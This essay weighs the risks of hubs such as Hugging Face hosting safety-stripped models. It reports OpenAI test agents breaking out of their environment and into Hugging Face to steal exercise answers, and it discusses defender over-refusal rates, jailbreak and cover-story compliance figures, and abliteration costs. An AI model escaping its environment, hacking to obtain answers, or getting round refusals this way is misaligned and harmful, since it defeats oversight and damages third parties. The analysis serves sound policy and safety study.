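Security staff need models that will read attack code. Some researchers need models that will write harmful text, and others study the effects of removing refusals. Few of them need a public, ungated copy of a safety-stripped model, because an unmodified open-weight model, a gated download or a copy they strip themselves is usually enough. The most cited example, an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, involved an unmodified model.

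### The attack on Hugging Face

The attackers were AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using other software. They were run by OpenAI, which didn't intend the attack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals of hacking requests and left off the filters it uses on public models. The models had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and broke in to steal them.

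Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset made one of the site's computers run the agents' code. From there, the agents collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five datasets that seemed connected to the exercises. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models.

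Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the attack. The staff then wanted a model to analyse the log of more than 17,000 actions, a task that would normally have taken days. They first tried commercial models, which meant sending real attack commands to other companies' computers, and those companies' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

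The staff switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. It deciphered most of the agents' disguised commands, and the analysis took hours. The decoding mattered because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the staff eventually recovered, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

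Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But its chief executive, Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His company depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Simon Willison, a developer who doesn't work there, reached a similar one in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), calling the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

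### GLM-5.2 still had its refusals

The model that Hugging Face used was a compressed copy from Nvidia that had not been safety-stripped, so a hub that banned stripped models would still have carried it. The incident is therefore good evidence for open weights and for running models locally, but only indirect evidence for hosting stripped models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) helps to explain why a stock model was enough. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gave the model 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even with a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit but had no openly malicious wording. A defender's request to decode a log is much more like those ten tasks.

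Other models have refused more readily because of the subject matter. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in a US competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Across all three, the refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for securing a system against attack. The study counted vague answers as refusals, and the models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

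Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed the statement of permission from such requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statement itself caused some of the refusals. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined permission with words such as "exploit", is much weaker evidence because, judging from the other percentages, it rests on only about ten requests. Still, there is some reason to distrust such statements, since Soni and Singh report that attackers have tricked models by pretending to do defensive work.

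A stripped model might have done Hugging Face's job less well. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared stock models from two families with the abliterated versions that huihui-ai had posted, using decisions that the stock models never refused to make. The abliterated versions differed in how optimistic their decisions were. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty, which would be a drawback for an investigator who needs to know how sure a model is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that suppressing refusals in four models that reason step by step before answering typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

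Stock models may become less permissive, however. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safeguards and planned to reserve its most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user complains that the model refuses in the same language as Claude. One complaint is weak evidence, but if new stock models start refusing to read attack code, defenders will have to use older ones or stripped copies.

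### What researchers use

Researchers can only test how well a model's safeguards resist removal by trying to remove them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared several newer open-weight models with their predecessors this way and found that the newer models kept more of their refusals in some families but not in others. The researchers made the altered copies themselves, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Copies altered by other people are of little use for this kind of comparison because researchers need to control how each model was altered.

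People who build filters for harmful content have more use for a ready-made stripped model. They need thousands of harmful examples to train a filter, and many models refuse to write them. *X-Guard* (2025) used an abliterated Llama that Maxime Labonne had shared publicly. The researchers had it answer harmful prompts from two existing collections, checked the answers with several other models, and translated about 39,000 of them to train a filter that works in 132 languages. They could have stripped a Llama model themselves, but using the public copy was less work.

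Other teams used models that still had their refusals. For *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025), the researchers needed harmful text to hide inside images. They couldn't use ChatGPT because of its moderation, so they used stock DeepSeek and Qwen models. For *Baszta* (2026), a Polish filter, a hosted GPT-5 model wrote some of the training examples. In the sexual category, the researchers kept 272 examples and discarded only 12 refusals. The need for a stripped model depends on what the filter has to recognise. *Baszta* needed short harmful requests, whereas *X-Guard* needed harmful answers, which a stock model is more likely to refuse to write.

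Research on how refusal works inside a model requires the weights, but usually not a safety-stripped copy. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* started from stock models and suppressed the relevant feature while they were running. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* is an exception because it studied the stripped copies that people download. Surveys that count and test uncensored models also need those copies.

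There is less evidence that refusal-free models are needed to simulate attackers. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks, but he did not say that any force has done so. NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. A police force could get a model from a group like NCITE or have a contractor make one, and would probably want to control who had access to it anyway.

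Reproducing published results depends on exact files more than any other use does. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Anyone checking the results in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* would need huihui-ai's files, because a newly stripped version of the same model might behave differently. For this purpose, deletion is much worse than gating. A hub could keep the files in an archive and give them to researchers who ask, without listing them in search.

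### Access without a public copy

The simplest substitute for downloading a stripped model is making one in-house. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. This is plausible for small models, but the largest need far more expensive hardware. A compressed copy also takes much less memory than the original, so someone who can run a stripped model may not have enough memory to make one.

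Gating would delay most researchers by a few minutes. Deciding whom to approve is harder, because the uploader is often a hobbyist who cannot check whether an applicant works at a university. Requiring users to log in and accept conditions would at least create a record of who downloaded the model.

Institutions can also share models privately. CAISI tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 after their developers had switched off the surrounding filters, though the models kept their refusal training. Few universities could expect similar access.

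The most developed substitutes are the trusted-access programs that AI companies run for security professionals. OpenAI began its program in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lets individuals and organisations apply to use GPT-5.5 for defensive work with fewer interruptions. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available to a smaller group for authorised attacks on systems. Members may not share their access with customers, and the models still refuse some requests. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the program only after the July attack.

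Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks and exploit development | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
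| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; reviewed with the US government |

Defense Access covers the kind of work Hugging Face needed in July, when Anthropic had an earlier version of the program. But a two-day wait is long in an attack that lasts less than five days, so a company would have to join beforehand. By default, it would also have to let Anthropic retain its data, including any stolen passwords in the logs. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself.

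These programs don't help most of the researchers described above. Anthropic's program changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help a biologist or someone building a hate speech filter. Neither program provides weights, so researchers can't use them to study how refusal works inside a model.

Companies can also release open-weight models designed for defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Cisco's Antares models, which look for vulnerabilities in code, and Shieldstral, Mistral's model for screening text and images. A specialised model can be very good at one job without answering every request, but an investigator decoding an unfamiliar attack may need a more general model.

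### Who gets left out

Critics of vetting argue that it favours large, well-known organisations in rich countries. Anthropic's terms partly support this. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a paid account and a government photo ID, but can't apply for the level that covers authorised attacks. A small testing firm can, but if it lacks a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. That requirement excludes a new firm or a consultant working alone, however skilled.

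Nationality can matter too. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, which could affect a contractor building simulations for counterterrorism training.

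The US government can override these decisions. In June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Lawfare reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Hugging Face could try Fable again in July, but by then defenders outside the United States had good reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. A downloaded model meets that need whether or not its refusals have been removed.

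Evidence about who gets refused is mostly anecdotal. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Claude blocked a security researcher's question about new settings in Git, a common programming tool. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that early approvals favoured people with public work tied to a particular organisation. Neither company's terms give figures for how many applicants it turns down or where they live, so the effect on people in poorer countries is unknown.

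Many of the people these programs exclude could still use a stock model like GLM-5.2. A ban on stripped models would most hurt those who need help that stock models refuse to give and who lack the hardware to alter a large model themselves. A login requirement would inconvenience them slightly, but an uploader who approved only people with university or company email addresses would shut many of them out again.

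## How much harm does hosting add when anyone can strip a public model?

Hosting a safety-stripped model probably adds some harm, mostly through people who would misuse one but wouldn't make their own or look for one elsewhere. The increase is smaller than download figures suggest, because many people who misuse these models have other ways to get the same help. No one knows how large the increase is, and it probably varies a great deal with the kind of model.

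The case against hosting is that a hub gives away models that will help with a scam or a cyberattack, in a place where millions of people look for models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that AI capabilities close to the best were now available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails".

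The main objection to removing stripped models is that everything needed to make them is public. If Hugging Face removed a stripped model, it would still host the stock model, and NPR reports that a free tool can remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes. On this view, removal would annoy people without stopping anyone from getting a stripped model.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this kind of objection into a method for estimating the marginal, or added, risk of open-weight models. Several of the 25 researchers worked for companies that host or release open models, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

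Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models and how society already defends against it. The analyst then gives evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, on subjects from scam emails to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, though this didn't mean they were wrong.

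The researchers then worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but once someone shares an image model trained on pictures of a particular woman, a person with no skill can use it to make fake ones of her.

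The second example matters more for hubs. Many general image models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop their spread. But they called a crackdown on models tailored to making these images "feasible and warranted". A hub may therefore have good reason to remove a derivative even though the model it came from will stay public.

The first example is now out of date. In February 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and they assumed better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

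Others soon took up the method. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, summarises the six steps, and the 2026 international safety report uses the same idea. These analyses mostly concern developers deciding whether to release a model's weights. A hub's decision about a stripped copy is narrower, because the unmodified model and the stripping tools will remain available whatever the hub does. So hosting will usually add less harm than the original release did.

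### A formula for the added harm

The counterfactual harm of hosting can be written as:

**added harm = N × (a1 − a0) × s × h**

- N is the number of people who would misuse a refusal-free model if they had one.
- a1 is the share of them who get one when the hub hosts such models.
- a0 is the share who get one anyway when it doesn't.
- s is the chance that having the model makes a harmful act succeed.
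- h is the harm that each act does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 60% of them get one when the hub hosts it, and each of those has a 2% chance of succeeding because of it. On average, 12 would succeed. How many of those successes hosting adds depends heavily on what people would do without the hub.

| Share who would get a model anyway (a0) | Calculation | Harmful acts that hosting adds |
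|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.02 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.02 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.02 | 2 |

A critic who blames the hub for every misuse of a model it hosted would count 12 misuses, which is 1.5 times the correct number in one case and six times the correct number in the other. Someone who says hosting makes no difference is claiming that a0 equals a1, meaning that none of the 1,000 people would give up without hub hosting.

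The same alternative is easy to count twice, once in a0 and once in s. Torrents, other hubs and home-made stripped models raise a0, because the person still gets a refusal-free model. Jailbreaks and stock models that answer despite their training lower s, because the person could have done the same thing without a refusal-free model.

The formula is least useful for catastrophes. If hosting gave a model to 100 more would-be attackers, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. If each had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, it would be one death. No available evidence could distinguish between those two chances, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

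### Documented misuse

Nobody knows N, and the recorded cases provide little evidence about it. NPR collected several in May 2026, including the pro-ISIS chat room member's claim about Trump Tower, which a nonprofit called the Counter Extremism Project found. The claim may have been a boast, and NPR doesn't report that an attack followed or where the person got the model. Someone recommended Heretic to the would-be scam caller, but Heretic is a tool for stripping models, not a finished model. That conversation could have gone the same way if every hub had banned stripped models.

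NPR also notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and generate sexual images of children despite their safeguards, so some misusers evidently don't need a stripped model.

There is better evidence that criminals are interested in these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found forum guides in which experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT, commercial chatbots for criminals. One skilled person can therefore supply many unskilled ones, with or without a hub. A weak stripped model may also help with part of a job. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites researchers who showed that an uncensored model could produce basic malware, which a more capable model with safeguards could then improve.

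Some criminals are more interested in stock models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models this capable could transform criminal hacking, because attackers could run them privately and use them at many stages of an operation. His argument is mostly about the stock model, so it would apply even if hubs carried no stripped copies.

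So far the predicted wave of attacks hasn't shown up in public records. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, but it does so only slightly, because a month is a short time and the victim of an attack rarely learns which model the attacker used. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, but no company has such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. Recorded cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if criminals prefer open ones.

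The best-documented harm comes from image models. Kapoor and colleagues cited several incidents in which people had used open models to make sexual images of real people, and the victims were easy to identify.

### What stripping added to GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on hacking. It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

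*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from two tests. The first, ExploitBench, used known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit, meaning working attack code, in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The second test was harder, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

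An exploit for a known flaw works only on people who haven't installed the fix, so a 12% success rate doesn't mean that one in eight attacks on ordinary users would succeed. A more worrying result came from a day-long session in which a researcher used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser. The model found several that were previously unknown and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took less than an hour of the researcher's own time, but the researcher was a professional who knew what to ask for and how to check the result. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

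The study also measured how much the refusals mattered. GLM-5.3 refuses a direct request to attack a critical system, so the researchers tried three ways to get around the refusal, running 50 simulated trials of each.

| Version of GLM-5.3 | How the researchers got around the refusals | Trials in which it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | A cover story | 64% |
| Stock | A trick that Claude's paying customers can't use | 92% |
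| Safety-stripped | Abliteration | 100% |

The last figure covers only those 50 trials, although Stokel-Walker reports it as compliance with all harmful requests. The stripped model still refused 2–12% of other, plainly harmful requests, down from over 90% before stripping. It answered science questions as well as before.

Stripping raised compliance by 36 percentage points compared with using a cover story on the stock model, but by only 8 points compared with the other trick. If everyone in the invented example knew these tricks, and whether they succeeded depended only on whether the model complied, the eight added acts would fall to about three with the cover story as the alternative and to fewer than one with the other trick. The true reduction would be smaller, because many people don't know the tricks or won't persist with them.

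Other tests suggest that stripping makes little difference to technical hacking requests. The Next Web reports that the stock GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. But GLM-5.2 refused most requests in which CAISI stated a malicious purpose. So stripping a model probably makes the most difference when the request is openly criminal or hateful and can't pass for ordinary work.

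Fasano and colleagues object mainly that Z.ai released a capable model "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and Vonk points out that Anthropic profits from the view that closed models are safer. Even if that view is right, removing every stripped copy of GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face would not resolve most of Anthropic's complaint.

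### The gap between open and closed models

Stripping can't make an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones, but open models are catching up.

In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

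GLM-5.3 came out soon afterwards. Vonk reports that CAISI put it about four months behind, but its scores vary a lot between testers.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
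| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

The Z.ai figures come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Much of the variation comes from how each tester counted and which closed model it chose for comparison. GLM-5.3 looks almost equal in Anthropic's comparison because the closed model, Mythos Preview, was already five months old. CAISI's comparison with the best US models better shows how far ahead defenders with access to those models are.

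The test results also go out of date quickly. In July, US and UK government testers found that another open model, Kimi K3, couldn't run code of its choice on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this in August as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". CAISI had scored Kimi K3 at 32%, and by September it had scored GLM-5.3 at almost twice that. A hub that decided in July that stripped models were too weak to worry about would have had to reconsider by September.

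AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. A hub that keeps stripped copies off its site for a few months after a release may give defenders a little more time to install fixes. It would have to act fast, since modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days.

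### Skilled attackers and novices

Woodward objects to the scale of offering stripped models "to one and all through Hugging Face." In the formula, removing them hardly reduces access for skilled attackers, who can strip a model themselves, but may reduce it a lot for novices. An example with two groups, again with invented numbers, shows why this difference matters.

| | Skilled attackers | Novices |
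|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers (N) | 100 | 900 |
| Share with a model if the hub hosts it (a1) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Share with a model if it doesn't (a0) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Chance that the model makes an act succeed (s) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Harmful acts that hosting adds | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Novices account for most of the added acts in this example, although each novice is only a tenth as likely to succeed as a skilled attacker. Using averages for all 1,000 people in the formula would give 6.9 acts instead of 4.1, because it would attribute some of the skilled attackers' ability to the novices. But skilled attackers may also do more damage per act, and if each of their acts did ten times as much harm as a novice's, they would account for more of the added harm.

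Weidmann, Heretic's developer, replied to this kind of criticism by telling Stokel-Walker that stripping "turns a model into an answering machine". He means that the model only answers, and the user decides what to do with the answer. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that most users are criminals, but it doesn't address Woodward's point, because a hub that offers stripped models to everyone will also supply more of the people who would misuse them. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

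The effort needed to strip a model depends on its size. Stripping a small one takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer, so hosting mainly saves a misuser the trouble of learning that a tool exists. Even this seems to matter, because only about a thousand accounts have published uncensored models, while those models have been downloaded tens of millions of times. But the people who downloaded them wouldn't necessarily all give up if they had to use the tool themselves.

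Stripping GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Vonk notes that the weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, so running the model is expensive too. If running it took eight rented processors at the same hourly price, it would cost another $4,400 in less than 12 days. A criminal group that can afford to run the model can probably afford to strip it. Most novices can't do either, so a free copy on Hugging Face is of little use to them.

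Some paid services now run stripped models for their customers. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes one. These services raise a0 for anyone willing to pay, though a customer who pays by card leaves a payment record and the company can close the account.

People can also jailbreak a hosted model instead, though this has become harder with the best ones. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their normal safeguards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful goals, and the models resisted most attempts but not all. Hosted open models resisted less. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again. A long simulated attack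 would have cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's own prices.

A model run on a company's servers is still a poor substitute for a stripped one if the user wants privacy, because the company can notice misuse and ban the user. But anyone who runs a stock open-weight model at home has as much privacy as someone who runs a stripped one, so removing stripped models from a hub wouldn't make private misuse visible.

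### The same obstacles for legitimate users

A removal that deters misusers will also deter legitimate users. Suppose that 10,000 people have good reasons to want a refusal-free model and face the same obstacles as the 1,000 misusers in the first example. If half of each group would get a model anyway, removal prevents two harmful acts and stops 1,000 legitimate users from getting a model. If only a fifth would get one anyway, it prevents eight acts and stops 4,000 legitimate users. In both cases, 500 legitimate users go without a model for each harmful act prevented.

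The availability of substitutes reduces both the benefits and the harms of hosting these models, so it makes a hub's decision less important without settling whether to remove them. If anyone can make a stripped model in minutes, as an advocate might argue, then most researchers would lose little from a ban. Critics who say that removal would keep the models from thousands of criminals have to accept that it would also keep them from many novelists and security testers.

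It matters more how much each legitimate user loses, how much harm each act does, and whether legitimate users and misusers really face the same obstacles. Many legitimate users would lose little by using a stock model instead. But a fraudster who expects to make money may try harder to find a copy than a novelist who is annoyed by refusals. If half of the misusers but only a fifth of the legitimate users would find another source, 2,000 legitimate users would lose access for each act prevented. With those shares reversed, 125 would.

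A hub may be able to improve that number by gating models, since people planning a crime have more reason than other users to avoid leaving a record, but they could also give a false name. Nobody seems to have measured how gating affects the two groups.

### When every hub can say the same

Any hub can argue that removing stripped models would achieve nothing because people would get them from other hubs. Each hub may be right about this, but together they can still cause a lot of harm by hosting the models.

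Suppose that three similar hubs host these models and, as in the first example, 60% of would-be misusers have one. If one hub removes its copies, most of its users go to the other two, so the share falls only to 58%, which prevents 0.4 harmful acts. If all three remove their copies, the share falls to 20%, which prevents eight. The hubs' separate estimates would add up to only 1.2 acts, so they would miss most of the harm that the hubs could prevent together.

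Removing one of thousands of uncensored models prevents almost nothing, since the user can pick another. A hub that judged each model by its own marginal risk could therefore keep them all, even if together they added considerably to the total harm. It makes more sense to estimate the effect of a rule that covers all similar models. Kapoor and colleagues recognised a related problem between organisations, saying that their method could reveal where developers and platforms need to act together but wouldn't make them do it.

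This excuse is weaker for Hugging Face than for smaller hubs, because so many people look there first. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 33% of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms, so about two thirds hadn't. That count includes some stock models, which other sites are especially likely to carry, so the share of stripped models with copies elsewhere may be lower. If Hugging Face didn't host these models, people would often have trouble finding a particular one, but they could still easily find some model that doesn't refuse.

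A hub that acts alone also risks losing uploaders and visitors to a more permissive competitor, so each hub has a reason to wait for the others. An agreement between the main hubs would remove that reason, but it would also hurt legitimate users more. If 10,000 legitimate users faced the same obstacles as the misusers, removal by one hub would leave 200 of them without a model, and joint removal would leave 4,000.

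## Can a hub draw the line by stated use, signalled intent or capability?

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title ended with "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, Audnai, stayed up with the same title minus the words "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model and not others, but the company didn't respond. Audnai was also advertising an unrestricted Kimi K3.1, and other accounts offered a DeepSeek derivative and a model called CyberStrike for attacks on computers.

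Hugging Face seems to have acted on the label, but a hub can use other criteria. Stated use is what the uploader says the model is for. Signalled intent is what a moderator can infer from the model's name, training data, example outputs and promotion. Capability is what testing shows the model can do. Each criterion works for some models, but a hub that relied on only one would either keep many of the models it was worried about or remove many it had no reason to.

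Hugging Face's own rule depends on purpose, since it bans content "designed to" gain unauthorised access. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also quotes a sentence that makes "clear violations" subject to immediate action. A model with "for offensive cyber" in its title clearly breaks the rule, which may be why Hugging Face removed that model and left the other one up.

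Experts disagree about what a model's lack of refusals shows about its purpose. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic", but his main worry was that open-weight models are becoming more capable, which applies to unmodified models too. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, doesn't think a lack of refusals implies a bad purpose. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, adds that Weidmann believes most of the demand for these models comes from legitimate research. Nobody has measured this, and the makers' tags suggest that role-play and fiction are more common uses.

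Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Stokel-Walker that the possible benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, and that makers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, wants something between models that developers control completely and models with almost every limit removed. He would like more research on customising a model without taking out all its safeguards.

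### Six models

Suppose a hub wants to keep out models for breaking into other people's computers. It receives six models, all derived from one open-weight model that is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

| Model | Rule based on stated use | Rule based on signalled intent | Rule based on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock model | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| General stripped model | Stays | Stays, unless missing refusals count as a signal | Goes |
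| The same weights, renamed for hacking | Goes, unless "authorised testing only" is a good enough excuse | Goes | Goes |
| Unlabelled fine-tune on exploit data | Stays | Stays, unless moderators learn about the training data | Goes |
| Model stripped of state censorship | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Adult role-play model | Stays | Stays | Goes |

The general stripped model and the one renamed for hacking are the same file, so a hub that removed only the renamed one would leave users just as able to hack as before. The unlabelled fine-tune is probably the most dangerous of the six, and nobody could identify it from its page. The capability column is the same for all six because each model has the hacking ability of the one it started from, though heavy role-play training may have slightly reduced it in the last. A rule based on capability is little use to a moderator, because it would remove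 a model made to discuss Taiwan and one made to write erotic fiction just because both could also write an exploit.

### Going by what uploaders say

A rule about stated use is easy to enforce and predictable, because moderators only have to read the model's page and uploaders know in advance what they may not write. Some uploaders openly advertise models for crime, and the rule removes those models.

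It also encourages other uploaders to add a disclaimer. On the page of the model that stayed up, *penclaw GLM 5.3 abliterated*, audnai writes that the model is for "authorized red-team, safety-research, and evaluation use by Audn and its partners", but also gives the general public instructions for running it. Another uploader, dealignai, advertises a model "built for offensive cybersecurity" in *GLM 5.3 CRACK Abliterated NVFP4* (2026), then limits it to authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), malware analysis and security research.

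If the hub accepts the word "authorised", it accepts nearly everyone, because anyone can use the word and the hub can't check it. If it doesn't, it has to remove models made for professional testers, such as WhiteRabbitNeo's, even though the makers have been honest about what the models are for.

The rule still has some effect. An uploader who can't put "hacking" in a title loses the people who search for that word. Some repackagers also search by keyword, as 10a Labs found with Triangle104, so a model without those keywords in its name is less likely to get a compressed copy. But an uploader who drops "for offensive cyber" and keeps "abliterated" loses very little reach, since "abliterated" still attracts both repackagers and people who want a model that won't refuse.

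A hub that removes models with honest labels and keeps those with vague ones will also know less, after a year or so, about what it is hosting, because moderators, like surveys of uncensored models, depend heavily on what makers write about their models.

### Going by signals

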